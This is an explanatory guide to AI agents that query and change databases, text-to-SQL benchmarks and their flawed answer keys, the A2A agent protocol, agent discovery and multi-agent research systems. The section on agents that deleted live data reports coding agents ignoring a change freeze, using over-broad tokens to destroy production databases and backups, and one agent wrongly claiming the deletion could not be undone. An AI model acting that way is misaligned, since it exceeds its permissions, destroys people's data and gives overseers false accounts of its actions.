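| Station | 7 | pump | P-3075 | 2024-05-20 | NULL |

NULL marks an empty field, so the last two pumps are still in their machines.

The manager of the Harbour has asked for a new boiler pump. The agent's program adds the name of the hotel, which it knows from the manager's login. The model reads the schema through a tool and works out that it needs both tables, since `machines` identifies the boiler and `parts` has the pump. It may also fetch a few sample rows to find out whether the database uses "pump" or "circulator". Then it writes the query:

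```sql
SELECT p.part_number
FROM machines AS m
JOIN parts AS p
  ON p.hotel = m.hotel
 AND p.machine_no = m.machine_no
WHERE m.hotel = 'Harbour'
  AND m.kind = 'boiler'
  AND p.part = 'pump'
  AND p.removed_on IS NULL;
```

The JOIN pairs each machine with its parts, and the conditions after WHERE keep only the pump now in the Harbour's boiler. The tool runs the query and returns one value, P-2560. A careful agent would check that it got exactly one row, then fetch the whole row to confirm the hotel and the date before asking any supplier about stock.

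### A valid query for the wrong pump

The model could just as easily have written this:

```sql
SELECT p.part_number
FROM machines AS m
JOIN parts AS p
  ON p.machine_no = m.machine_no
WHERE m.hotel = 'Harbour'
  AND m.kind = 'boiler'
  AND p.part = 'pump'
ORDER BY p.fitted_on DESC
LIMIT 1;
```

The JOIN no longer requires the hotels to match, so the database pairs the Harbour's boiler with the parts of machine number 7 in every hotel. The query then selects the most recently fitted pump, which is a sensible way to find the current one, but the newest pump in these results is in the Station's dishwasher, so the query returns P-3075. If the Harbour's pump had been newer, the same faulty query would have returned the right number, and a developer who tested it that day would have approved it.

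A missing condition in a query produces no error, unlike a misspelt column name. *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* (Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google and their co-authors, calls such failures deceptive because the data returned is often plausible enough for the user to act on.

People who write SQL for a living make the same mistakes. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from the reference answers that human annotators wrote for two well-known tests. Some joins produced duplicate rows that the annotator hadn't removed. One question was about utility patents, but the query included every kind of patent. Another asked for the "doctor's diagnosis" in a medical database where two tables have a Diagnosis column, and the wording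 didn't make clear which one to use.

Alrashed and colleagues tested two ways to catch these errors before the user receives an answer. In the first, a fresh copy of the model, without access to the original reasoning, translates the SQL back into plain language and compares the result with the question. For the faulty query above, the translation would be roughly "the newest pump in any machine with the same number as the Harbour's boiler", which is not what the manager wanted. In the second, the model invents a small database with the same schema, works out the right answer by reading it, and then runs the query to see if the results agree. The invented database would need at least two hotels to expose the missing condition.

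These checks flagged 64% of the errors made by a leading text-to-SQL system and missed the rest. When a check flags an error, the system can decline to answer. The hotel's agent could then ask the manager to read the number off the old pump, which takes a minute and costs much less than ordering the wrong part.

### How much SQL to leave to the model

An agent that can write its own SQL can answer questions that nobody planned for, such as which pumps failed within two years of being installed. However, the model then has to work out every join and filter itself.

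With a parameterised query, a developer writes and tests the SQL once, leaving gaps for the values. The agent gets a tool such as `current_part`, which takes the machine and the part as inputs, and the program fills in the hotel. The database treats whatever fills a gap as a value, never as SQL, so a strange part name can't change the query. The model can still supply the wrong value, but it can't leave out the hotel condition. However, the tool handles only one kind of question.

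Many companies use an approach in between, a set of agreed business definitions often called a semantic layer. People decide once what "current part" or "occupied room" means, and the model builds its request from those terms. This helps with questions that combine familiar terms in new ways, but someone has to write the definitions. In *CoeusBI*, Lian, Li and colleagues describe a system at the Chinese technology company Baidu that automates part of this work. They had found that frequent joins made generated SQL less accurate, so an agent prepares views (stored queries that behave like tables) in advance, and a live question usually needs only one. Ordinary code then produces the final SQL. Thousands of people at Baidu use the system each day.

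For the hotel, a `current_parts` view could contain the correct join, including the hotel condition. A mistake in the view would affect every query that used it, but a developer would have to fix it in only one place. A parameterised query is enough for the pump lookup alone, and the agent can use free SQL for the manager's unusual questions.

### Scores on BIRD and Spider 2.0

BIRD is the most widely used text-to-SQL benchmark. *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs* describes its 12,751 pairs of questions and queries over 95 databases, in fields from hockey to healthcare. The data is often messy, as it is in real companies, and many questions come with a hint about the meaning of a term. To score an answer, the test program runs the model's query and the reference query and compares the results. A group of data engineers and database students scored 92.96%.

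In 2023, GPT-4 scored 54.89% on a text-to-SQL benchmark, which tests how well models turn questions into database queries. By June 2026, Google's specialised system had reached 80.04%, against about 72.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*. In late August, *Putting Task Expertise into RL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) put the best leaderboard score at 82% and said that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra could reach the mid-80s. The paper's own model, trained on questions that experts had checked, passed the human score of 92.96%. It wrote 16 queries for each question and took the most common result, which cost $0.56 per question. The model was tested on a separate, expert-verified set of questions, so its score isn't directly comparable with the human one.

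XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* is closer to the work of a large company, with 632 tasks from real business applications. Its databases often have more than 1,000 columns, and answers can run to over 100 lines of SQL. The main leaderboard uses 547 tasks on Snowflake, a commercial data platform. OpenAI's o1-preview, a leading model when the benchmark came out in 2024, scores 23.58% there with the benchmark's standard agent program. By the end of May 2026, the top score was 90.31%.

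A good part of these gains comes from the program around the model. The leaderboard lists Claude Sonnet 4 at 25.78% with the standard program, 38.39% with a second and 61.43% with a third. These programs typically narrow the columns first, then write several candidate queries and repair the ones that fail.

### When the question is unclear

BIRD and Spider 2.0 mostly give the model a complete question to turn into a query. A hotel manager is more likely to ask for something vague, get an answer, and then ask for something else. *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 600 tasks based on this kind of exchange. Each starts with a request that the model can't answer correctly without clarification, for example because the researchers removed a definition from the documentation. A second request follows, which may depend on changes the model made during the first. Another language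 model plays the user, and a budget limits how many questions the agent can ask.

When the agents could choose their own steps, the best of seven models, GPT-5, completed both requests in 17% of tasks. In a more scripted conversation, it completed both in only 8.67%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 16.33%. GPT-5 seems to have had more trouble asking questions than writing SQL, because it did much better when the researchers gave it the clarifications two other models had obtained. All seven models date from 2025, so current ones would probably score higher.

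BIRD-INTERACT also covers tasks that change data. When GPT-5 could choose its own steps, it completed the first request in 58.42% of data-management tasks, such as adding or deleting records, but in only 15.61% of analysis tasks. Huo and colleagues suggest the gap arises because data management follows standard patterns, while analysis depends on each company's own logic.

### Errors in the answer keys

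All these scores depend on the reference answers, and many of those are wrong. Jin and colleagues built an agent that ran test queries to look for faults, then had human experts judge everything it flagged. They found errors in 263 of 498 questions in a smaller official BIRD set (52.8%) and in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0 tasks on Snowflake whose SQL answers were public (62.8%). An error could be in the question, the hint or the query. The Spider figure is for the answers as of August 2025, which the maintainers updated that October. According to *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (2026), the maintainers also found that many tasks have several valid answers, although they had originally published only one query for each.

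To measure how errors in the questions affect rankings, Jin and colleagues randomly selected 100 BIRD questions, corrected the 48 that needed it, and ran 16 text-to-SQL agents on both versions. Agents moved five places on average. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% accuracy and from seventh place to a tie for first, while the previous leader dropped to seventh and the runner-up to eleventh.

Some of the gains came from the SQL keyword DISTINCT, which removes duplicates. In several reference answers, the annotator had left it out and so counted the same item more than once. CHESS had included it and lost marks, while another agent had twice made the annotator's mistake and received credit.

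The small sample doesn't explain most of the change in the agents' ranking. On the 100 uncorrected questions, the ranking closely matched the one for the full BIRD development set, with a correlation of 0.85 (1 would mean an identical order). After the corrections, the correlation was 0.32. With only 100 questions, though, chance alone could reorder agents with similar scores.

Faulty answer keys can make a system look worse than it is. When Alrashed and colleagues checked three older benchmarks, including BIRD, they found that more than two-thirds of the apparent failures came from wrong reference answers. Scores can also be too high because, as Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) point out in *ParSEval*, a single fixed test database often misses errors that appear only when the data has duplicates or empty fields. Similarly, the faulty pump query works until the Station gets a newer pump.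 Their software generates databases on which the system's query and the reference query give different results. A company choosing a system would learn more from testing it on fifty of its own questions, with answers its staff have checked, than from a difference of a few places on the leaderboard.

### Changing records safely

Agents mostly read data at Honeycomb, a software monitoring company. Honeycomb's *What Comes After Observability?* reports that customers' agents make nearly 20% of interactive queries each month, that agents account for about 2 million query runs a month, and that the overwhelming majority of their tool calls just run queries. The agents' queries haven't led people to run fewer of their own. An agent's query also costs Honeycomb about half as much to serve as a person's, partly because agents search shorter periods of time. Honeycomb's data records how software behaves,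 so the share of reads may be quite different for business databases.

The hotel's agent has to write as well. Once the fitter has replaced the pump, it must mark the old one as removed and add the new one. If only the first change goes through, the database will show a boiler without a pump. A transaction groups the changes so that either all of them take effect or none do:

```sql
BEGIN;

UPDATE parts
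SET removed_on = DATE '2026-11-18'
WHERE hotel = 'Harbour' AND machine_no = 7
  AND part = 'pump' AND removed_on IS NULL;

INSERT INTO parts
VALUES ('Harbour', 7, 'pump', 'P-2560', DATE '2026-11-18', NULL);

COMMIT;
```

The program can cancel all its changes with ROLLBACK until it runs COMMIT, so it can preview an update before making it permanent. The database reports how many rows the UPDATE changed, and the program can compare that with the one row it expected. If the model had left out the hotel again, the count would be two, because the Station's dishwasher pump also matches, and the program could roll back. ROLLBACK can't undo the changes after COMMIT, and it can't cancel an order with the supplier at any point, because the order is in another company's system.

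For lookups, the agent should log in through a read-only role, a database account that can't change anything. The database then rejects an UPDATE or DELETE no matter what the model writes. A read-only role doesn't stop an agent from passing on confidential data it has read. For the repair record, a separate role could allow changes only to `parts`.

Some changes need a person's approval. In the Model Context Protocol's July release announcement, the database company Supabase welcomed the new way for servers to ask users questions, because its tools could then ask for confirmation before running a query that would delete data. Developers can also have the agent try changes on a test copy and keep backups in case a change goes wrong. The test copy and backups need to be separate from the live database, and in the cases below that separation was missing or incomplete.

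### Agents that deleted live data

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a company that hosts software projects. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had instructed the agent to freeze all changes, but it could still write to the live database. The agent then wrongly told him that it couldn't undo the deletion. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes, and Lemkin recovered the data. Replit's *Data recovery* now describes separate databases for development and live use, each with its own way to restore earlier data.

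In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the software startup PocketOS's live database and the attached backups in about nine seconds. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when a login failed. According to SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds*, it then used a token (a password for programs) with much broader permissions than the task required. The agent used the token to make one API call to Railway, the company that hosted the database. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports the founder's complaint that Railway's API required no confirmation and that the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data.

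The agent had removed the storage underneath the database rather than deleting rows through SQL, so neither a transaction nor a read-only database role would have prevented the loss. PocketOS had to work from an old backup with large gaps, and its founder began to reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later restored the data from its own backups, as it confirmed in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. It also changed its API so that deletions no longer take effect immediately, according to Botcrawl.

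When the founder asked the agent to explain what had happened, it replied that it had guessed and had acted without permission, which is where the Live Science headline comes from. Such a reply is newly generated text and may not match what led to the deletion. Lemkin's agent had been wrong even about whether a rollback was possible, so logs and documentation are a better guide after an accident.

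TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* also covers the case of Alexey Grigorev, whose Claude Code agent deleted the live database of his teaching site, DataTalks.Club. The agent was trying to clean up duplicates it had created by mistake. Amazon's cloud division restored the data within 24 hours, after Grigorev paid for a higher level of support. He then turned on deletion protection, added backups in more places and began testing every day that he could restore them, but left the agent as it was. PocketOS needed a backup that the agent's token couldn't reach. Restore tests alone wouldn't have saved it, since its attached backups may have worked until the agent deleted the volume.

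## How agents find each other and hand over tasks

The hotel's agent now has the part number and a supplier that can deliver the pump. The agent still needs an engineer to fit it, and the repair firm takes bookings through its own agent.

The hotel's agent hands over the booking by sending a request, as it would for a tool call, but what happens next is much less predictable. The `check_stock` tool takes the inputs listed in its schema, does one thing and replies within seconds. The firm's agent accepts a request in ordinary language and works out the steps itself. It may search the engineers' diaries, wait hours for a dispatcher to confirm, ask whether the boiler burns gas or oil, or turn the job down.

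Developers call such an agent opaque because outsiders can't see its model, tools, memory or plan. In *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, Ghumare (2026) says this opacity explains much of the design of the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). The hotel's agent has only a description of the other agent, an identifier for the job and a series of progress reports to work with.

### Reading the agent card

An A2A agent describes itself in an agent card, a JSON file that its owner normally publishes at a fixed path on its website. The hotel's program fetches `https://repairs.example/.well-known/agent-card.json` and gets something like this:

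```json
{
  "name": "Visit scheduler",
  "description": "Books, moves and cancels visits by heating engineers.",
  "version": "2.1.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    {"url": "https://repairs.example/a2a/grpc",
     "protocolBinding": "GRPC", "protocolVersion": "1.0"},
    {"url": "https://repairs.example/a2a/json",
     "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON", "protocolVersion": "1.0"}
  ],
  "capabilities": {"streaming": true, "pushNotifications": true},
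  "securitySchemes": {
    "login": {"httpAuthSecurityScheme": {"scheme": "Bearer"}}},
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["application/json"],
  "skills": [
    {"id": "book-visit", "name": "Book a repair visit",
     "description": "Arranges a visit to repair a boiler or radiator.",
     "tags": ["boiler", "heating", "appointment"],
     "examples": ["Replace a circulation pump this week"]}
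  ]
}
```

Ordinary code can handle most of this. `supportedInterfaces` lists the available connection types in the firm's order of preference, and the hotel's program takes the first one it supports. A2A has three official types: JSON-RPC, which MCP also uses; gRPC, which sends compact binary messages; and HTTP+JSON, which uses ordinary web requests. The A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires an agent to offer the same functions over every type it supports, so the hotel can skip gRPC and use the second entry without losing any functions. The card also specifies how to log in, but the hotel has to get the credentials separately, for instance by opening an account with the firm.

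The `skills` part is for the model. It contains a name, a description, keywords and sample requests, but unlike a tool's schema, it doesn't list required inputs. The firm can also sign the card so that clients can detect tampering.

### From a message to an appointment

The hotel's agent doesn't want to buy the pump before it has a date, so it asks for a visit first:

```http
POST /a2a/json/message:send HTTP/1.1
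Host: repairs.example
Content-Type: application/a2a+json
Authorization: Bearer <the hotel's token>
A2A-Version: 1.0

{"message": {
   "messageId": "msg-41",
   "role": "ROLE_USER",
   "parts": [{"text": "We need a new circulation pump fitted in our boiler. The part, P-2560, can be here by 17 November. When can you come after that?"}]},
 "configuration": {"returnImmediately": true}}
```

`ROLE_USER` only means that the message comes from the client's side. The firm can't tell from it whether the manager or a program wrote the text.

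By default, the call stays open until the job ends or the firm's agent needs something. Ghumare suspects that this default causes many timeouts, since a connection rarely lasts through a job that takes hours. Setting `returnImmediately` to true avoids the wait. The A2A specification is inconsistent about the default. Two passages describe the call as always returning at once, and a worked example gets an unfinished job back without setting the field, so it is safest for developers to set it explicitly.

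The firm's agent can answer a simple question, such as its opening hours, with a single message. For a booking, it creates a task, a record with its own identifier, say `t-8841`, and a state. These are the eight working states:

| State | Example for the pump | What the hotel's agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The firm has received the request | Waits |
| Working | Its agent is searching the diaries | Waits, or asks to cancel |
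| Input required | Does the boiler burn gas or oil? | Answers under the same task identifier |
| Authorisation required | Only a weekend visit is free, and the firm wants approval for the surcharge | Gets approval |
| Completed | The firm has a result | Collects it |
| Failed | The booking system broke down | Tries again or goes elsewhere |
| Cancelled | The firm stopped at the hotel's request | Nothing |
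| Rejected | The firm doesn't serve the area | Goes elsewhere |

(A ninth value covers tasks whose state is unknown.) In the simplest successful case with one question, the task goes from submitted to working, then to input required. The hotel's agent looks up the boiler in its database and answers "gas". The task returns to working and ends as completed, with the result attached as an artifact:

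```json
{"artifactId": "visit-1",
 "name": "Appointment",
 "parts": [{"mediaType": "application/json",
            "data": {"date": "2026-11-18", "from": "09:00",
                     "to": "11:00", "price_eur": 140}}]}
```

Results belong in artifacts because agents don't have to keep every message. A client that loses its connection may never receive a message the firm's agent sent during the task, but it can fetch the task and its artifacts later.

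A completed task accepts no further messages. If the manager then prefers Thursday, the hotel's agent has to start a new task, which can refer to the old one and share its `contextId`, the identifier that groups related tasks. A cancel request asks the firm's agent to stop working on the booking, but it may arrive after the engineer's visit has been booked. The hotel's agent then has to start a new task to cancel the visit.

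As with a repeated order in MCP, resending the first message after a broken connection could leave the hotel with two visits. The firm's agent may use the `messageId` to recognise a repeat, but the specification doesn't require it to.

### Polling, streaming and callbacks

Suppose the firm needs six hours because a dispatcher has to confirm the visit. A2A gives the hotel's program three ways to find out what has happened.

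With polling, the program requests the task's state at regular intervals. One request every five minutes adds up to 72 in six hours. Nearly all of them return "working", and updates arrive two and a half minutes late on average. But polling needs no special support from the firm, and it works from behind a firewall that blocks incoming connections. Ordinary code can do the polling, so the hotel doesn't have to pay for a model call each time.

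With streaming, the program keeps one connection open and receives each change as it happens, which suits a manager watching the screen. If the connection breaks, the program can subscribe again. The new stream starts with the task's current state, but messages sent during the gap may be lost. If the task ended during the gap, subscribing returns an error and the program has to fetch the task instead.

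With callbacks, which the specification calls push notifications, the hotel gives the firm a web address and a password for it. The firm's server then sends a short message there whenever the task changes. Six hours of work might produce four messages, and neither side has to hold a connection open. However, the hotel needs an address that the firm can reach. The firm has to try to deliver each message at least once, but it may give up after repeated failures or deliver the same message twice. For the pump, a sensible developer would use a callback and also poll once an hour in case the callback fails.

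### A missing header means version 0.3

The request above includes the header `A2A-Version: 1.0`. If the hotel's program leaves it out, the firm's server must treat the request as version 0.3, the previous version. This rule keeps clients written for 0.3 working, since they don't have to send the header. But a developer who omits the header expecting the latest version will get 0.3 instead.

Version 1.0 dropped the `kind` label that 0.3 put on each part of a message. It also renamed the `completed` state to `TASK_STATE_COMPLETED`, so a client that looks for the old name might wait forever for a task that has already finished. A server that supports only 1.0 will reject any request without the header, while a server that supports both versions will try to read it by the 0.3 rules, even if it is a 1.0 message.

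Versions 0.3 and 1.0 are both in use. The working group finalized version 1.0 on 12 March 2026, but according to the second part of Ghumare's guide, the official JavaScript kit didn't fully support it until 22 July. Vectara's *A2A Protocol*, the reference for the company's live service, describes 0.3 endpoints. A firm can serve clients using either version by listing each version as a separate interface on its card.

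### Finding a firm without knowing its address

The card's fixed path only helps if the hotel already knows the firm's website. The A2A specification mentions catalogues that clients can search, but Ghumare points out that it doesn't define a standard one. By contrast, Petrova and colleagues explain that FIPA, whose 1990s agent language came up in the first section, gave each platform a Directory Facilitator, a central list of agents and their services. An A2A card is easier to publish because it needs no central list, but a client that doesn't already know the firm's website has no obvious way to find it.

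Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD), which Microsoft, Google, the AI platform Hugging Face and others introduced in June 2026, is meant to fill this gap. It works much like web search. The repair firm lists its agent in a catalogue file on its own domain, and discovery services collect and index these files. When the hotel's agent needs an engineer, it describes the task to a service in ordinary language and gets back matching agents and tools, with details of who runs each one and how to connect. The hotel's agent then contacts its choice through the protocol listed in the entry, such as A2A or MCP. Google's *Announcing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification* adds that the entries include information for verifying who published them.

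Microsoft expects many discovery services rather than one global list, and says in *Introducing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification* that "Whoever runs the discovery service controls the answer set." Microsoft presents this as an advantage, since a hotel chain could run a service that returns only firms it has approved. For the repair firm, winning new customers may depend on someone else's ranking rules. The specification also leaves the hotel to decide whether to trust a firm.

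ARD is still at an early stage. API Evangelist's independent profile, *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)*, describes it as a version 0.9 draft by three authors, with no foundation or charter behind it. GitHub already uses it to let its Copilot assistant find tools during a task, and Hugging Face uses it to search its own collection.

Two other projects address the same problem. AGNTCY began at the network equipment company Cisco and now belongs to the Linux Foundation. It covers discovery and identity, and its directory describes agents in a shared format. The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) gives each agent a decentralised identifier, which its owner controls with cryptographic keys. It passes messages between agents without a central registry.

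### Who runs A2A, and who uses it

In June 2025, Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. That August, IBM's competing Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) merged into A2A, and IBM engineers joined A2A's steering committee, according to the blog post *MCP vs A2A in 2026*. On 17 August 2026, A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP. The Linux Foundation runs the Agentic AI Foundation too, so the move mainly groups the two protocols together.

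The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported in April that more than 150 organisations supported A2A, up from about 50 at launch. Most of that growth may have come early, because *MCP vs A2A in 2026* dates the figure of 150 to July 2025. "Support" can mean anything from a logo on a website to a working product. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have built A2A into their cloud platforms, which makes it available to many developers but doesn't show how many use it.

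The Agentic AI Foundation's announcement, *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), gives the clearest named deployments. It reports that the Chinese phone maker Huawei has made A2A the standard link between Celia, its phones' built-in assistant, and the agents inside apps. Celia can hand a long job to an app's agent or ask it for recommendations. WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, is among the first large apps to connect this way to the assistants of Huawei and other phone makers, so users can ask the assistant to send a message or start a call.

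The foundation is promoting its own project and gives no figures for users, tasks or failures. Huawei controls the platform through which Celia and the apps connect, so it can set rules for both sides in advance. This is easier than connecting a hotel with a repair firm it has never used.

### The same message with two meanings

The Linux Foundation's April announcement credits A2A with "a common semantic model". In the same document, the Cisco engineer Luca Muscariello calls A2A "the syntactic layer" and treats richer semantics as future work. Syntactic interoperability means that two systems can read each other's messages, and semantic interoperability means that they interpret those messages the same way. Both descriptions of A2A are partly right, because it defines a task and its states for all agents but leaves the content of the task to the two agents involved.

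The appointment in the artifact above shows how much this leaves open. The hotel's agent asked when the firm could come. The firm's agent may have found a free slot, held it until the customer confirms, and marked the task as completed because it had answered the question. If the hotel's agent takes "completed" to mean "booked", it will order the pump, but no engineer will come on 18 November. The hotel's agent could also misread the price of 140 euros, which could be for the whole job or just the call-out. Checking the messages against the specification won't catch either mistake, because every message follows it.

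FIPA ACL would have prevented the first misunderstanding because it treated "propose" and "inform" as different acts, while A2A's labels only show whether a message comes from the client's side or the agent's. The two sides would still have needed a further agreement, like the one in the Agentcities experiment, to establish what the 140 euros covered. FIPA also sets conditions on what the sender believes, which no one outside an opaque agent can check.

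Agents built on language models have a great advantage over FIPA's because they can ask for clarification in ordinary language. The hotel's agent can ask, "Is the visit confirmed, and does the price include labour?" A misunderstanding is then easy to fix if the model notices that there might be one, but the tests of unclear database requests in the last section suggest that it won't always notice.

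Companies can also agree on meanings in advance. A2A allows extensions, which are extra rules that an agent lists on its card and can make compulsory. Heating firms could define an extension for repair visits, with separate fields for a held slot, a confirmed booking and each part of the price. This would work well within the trade, but it is the same kind of side agreement that Agentcities needed, and someone would have to get the firms to adopt it.

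The problem starts before the first message. Ghumare notes that A2A defines no semantics for skills, so an agent's owner can describe them in any words. One firm may use the keyword "heating" and another "HVAC", and a model or a hand-written table has to match these keywords to the hotel's request.

### What the protocols can't express

Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, asked whether the protocols give a group of agents the means to decide together. They derived six requirements from research on organisations, earlier work on agents and standards for companies. These were membership, structured debate, voting, a record of dissent, escalation to a human, and an audit trail that can't be secretly altered. They read the specifications of five protocols as they stood in June 2026 and gave each protocol two points for every requirement it fully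 met, one for every requirement it partly met and none otherwise, for a maximum of 12. Only features written into the specification counted, not those developers might build on top.

| Protocol | Score out of 12 | Partly met |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | 1 | Audit trail |
| A2A | 1 | Membership |
| ACP (IBM) | 2 | Membership, debate |
| ANP | 0 | None |
| ERC-8004 | 2 | Membership, audit trail |

(ERC-8004 is a draft standard for recording agents' identities and reputations on the Ethereum blockchain.) No protocol fully met any requirement. None had a mechanism for voting or dissent or, according to the paper's assessment, for escalating to a human.

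For example, Kang and Diponegoro describe five agents that decide whether a company's system design complies with its rules. One agent challenges a claim, all five cast sealed votes, and the loser's objection goes into the final record. A2A could carry these messages as text or data, but it has no rules for them, so an ordinary A2A program couldn't reject a vote from an agent outside the group or detect that the objection had disappeared. Each company would have to write those rules itself, and two companies' versions might not work together.

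The scores depend on some debatable judgements. The paper gives A2A no credit for human escalation, yet the A2A specification has a state for tasks that need authorisation, and one of its examples is human approval before a destructive action. If the hotel's agent is working for another agent, it can pass the request up the chain until it reaches someone who can approve it. A2A doesn't define when an agent must ask for approval, so it doesn't fully meet the requirement, but it seems to deserve partial credit under the paper's rules. The paper also scores ACP as a separate protocol, although ACP had merged into A2A ten months earlier.

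The low totals don't mean the protocols are bad at handing over work, which is A2A's purpose. The hotel can book an engineer without a vote, but the gap matters more to a bank or a drug company that wants several agents to weigh a decision and must later show how they reached it. Kang and Diponegoro think A2A's extensions could fill the gap, but found that nobody had yet proposed one for this purpose.

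### Rivals or layers

The Agentic AI Foundation presents its projects as complementary layers. MCP connects an agent to its tools, A2A connects it to other agents, and a separate program called agentgateway controls the traffic. In the pump example, the hotel's agent reaches the repair firm through A2A, and the firm's agent might use MCP to read the engineers' diaries. The hotel would use ARD before either of these, to look for a firm.

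Others see the protocols as competitors. Branscombe (2026), in *The protocol proliferation problem*, quotes David Mooter, an analyst at the research company Forrester, who calls the situation a "land grab" by organisations that each want a stake in the new field. Even the names overlap. ACP can stand for IBM's protocol, for the Agent Client Protocol, which connects coding agents to editors, or for the Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and Stripe. *MCP vs A2A in 2026* compares the protocols to TCP/IP, on which the internet runs, and its more rigorous rival OSI. According to the post, TCP/IP won because it arrived first and spread before anyone could catch up.

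That comparison suits A2A and IBM's ACP, which did the same job until A2A absorbed ACP. It suits MCP and A2A less well, since many companies will use both. The two now overlap, though. MCP tools can request input from the user partway through a call, and MCP's Tasks extension lets slow jobs run in the background. The repair firm could therefore offer a `book_visit` tool through MCP instead of an agent through A2A. If every booking needs the same five facts, the tool may be the better choice, because a schema can require all five and label the price precisely. An agent is more useful when the firm can't predict what it will need to ask.

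Competition is most direct in discovery, where ARD, AGNTCY and ANP overlap and none has clearly won. Branscombe observes that whoever controls how agents find services also influences which services they find. In April, the Linux Foundation added consolidating registry work to A2A's roadmap. Two months later, ARD became another proposal, supported by several of A2A's main backers. For now, a repair firm that wants every kind of agent to find it may need an agent card, an ARD catalogue, an entry in AGNTCY's directory and an ANP identity.

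## Dividing one task among several agents

The hotel's agent had to involve the repair firm's agent, because only the firm can book its engineers. Developers also split tasks among their own agents, even when one agent could reach every tool involved. The extra agents are then optional, and are worth the added cost only if they make the work faster or better.

### Four arrangements

In a pipeline, a developer fixes the order of the agents, and each agent works on the output of the one before. For a monthly maintenance report, one agent might collect the repair records from the database, a second summarise them and a third check the summary. Agents pass on only their finished output, so a later agent can't easily tell how well supported it is. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline that had to estimate a probability. The later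 agents turned the evidence they received into a confident figure without checking whether that evidence had any substance.

An orchestrator is an agent or program that splits the task while the task is running. It sends each worker a written brief, and the worker sends back a result. Workers normally don't see each other's briefs or results, so the orchestrator has to pass on anything one worker should know about another's work.

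In a handoff, one agent passes the conversation to another and stops working on it. If a guest asks a hotel's booking agent to correct a bill, the agent might call a tool named `transfer_to_billing`. The program then continues the conversation with the billing agent's instructions and tools, and usually keeps all the earlier messages. A handoff saves no time because only one agent works at a time, but it keeps each agent's instructions and tool list short.

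Peers work without an orchestrator, either by exchanging messages or by sharing a workspace such as a database or a folder of files. In a shared workspace, each agent looks at what the others have done, claims a piece of work and saves the result there. Peers can correct each other, but they can also talk each other out of a right answer. In another case from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, the agents' criticism of each other suppressed a correct minority estimate.

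### A research task with three workers

Suppose the owner of the two hotels wants to replace the gas boilers with heat pumps. She asks which models would suit, what they would cost to run and which grants are available. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a June 2025 account of the research feature in its Claude applications, describes an orchestrator for broad questions like these.

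The orchestrator first plans the research and saves the plan outside its context window, because the system cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens. It then writes the briefs. According to Anthropic, each worker needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. For the heat pumps, the briefs could contain the following:

| Worker | Objective | Where to look | What to return | What to leave out |
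|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Find heat pumps with an output of at least 60 kW | Manufacturers' data sheets | Model, efficiency, noise level, price | Grants |
| Grants | Find grants open to hotels this year | Government websites | Amount, deadline, conditions | Choice of model |
| Demand | Work out how much heat each hotel uses | Two years of gas bills, current tariffs | Yearly demand, energy prices | Choice of model |

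Boundaries between the workers' tasks prevent duplicated work. In an early version of Anthropic's system, the orchestrator gave workers instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker looked into the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others both researched 2025 supply chains. Early orchestrators also sometimes started 50 workers for a simple question. Anthropic therefore added rules of thumb to the orchestrator's own instructions: one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four workers for a comparison, and more than ten only for complex research.

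The workers search at the same time and return their reports to the orchestrator, which has to combine the findings rather than just join the reports together. For example, calculating the running cost requires both the demand worker's figure for heat use and the models worker's figure for pump efficiency. If the Harbour uses 200,000 kWh of heat a year, and a pump delivers four units of heat for each unit of electricity, it will need 50,000 kWh of electricity a year. At 0.25 euros per kWh, that comes to 12,500 euros a year.

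The orchestrator can also find that something is missing. Say the grant covers only pumps with certain refrigerants. The worker researching pump models saw the refrigerant on every data sheet but left it out of its report because the brief didn't mention it. The orchestrator then has to start another worker to reread the same data sheets. It couldn't have corrected the first worker halfway through, because the orchestrator in the 2025 system waited for a whole set of workers to finish before continuing. Once the research is complete, a separate agent matches the claims in the answer to their sources.

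### What the extra tokens buy

Anthropic reports that running three to five workers in parallel, each making several tool calls at once, cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions.

Workers also start with fresh context windows, which can save tokens because each request repeats the earlier exchange. With the figures from the first section (2,000 tokens of instructions and 500 per call), a single agent that makes 30 calls processes 294,500 tokens. Three workers that make ten calls each process 3 × 49,500 = 148,500 tokens, and an orchestrator that starts them all at once adds about 5,500. The team therefore uses roughly half as many tokens as the single agent, although caching narrows the difference in price.

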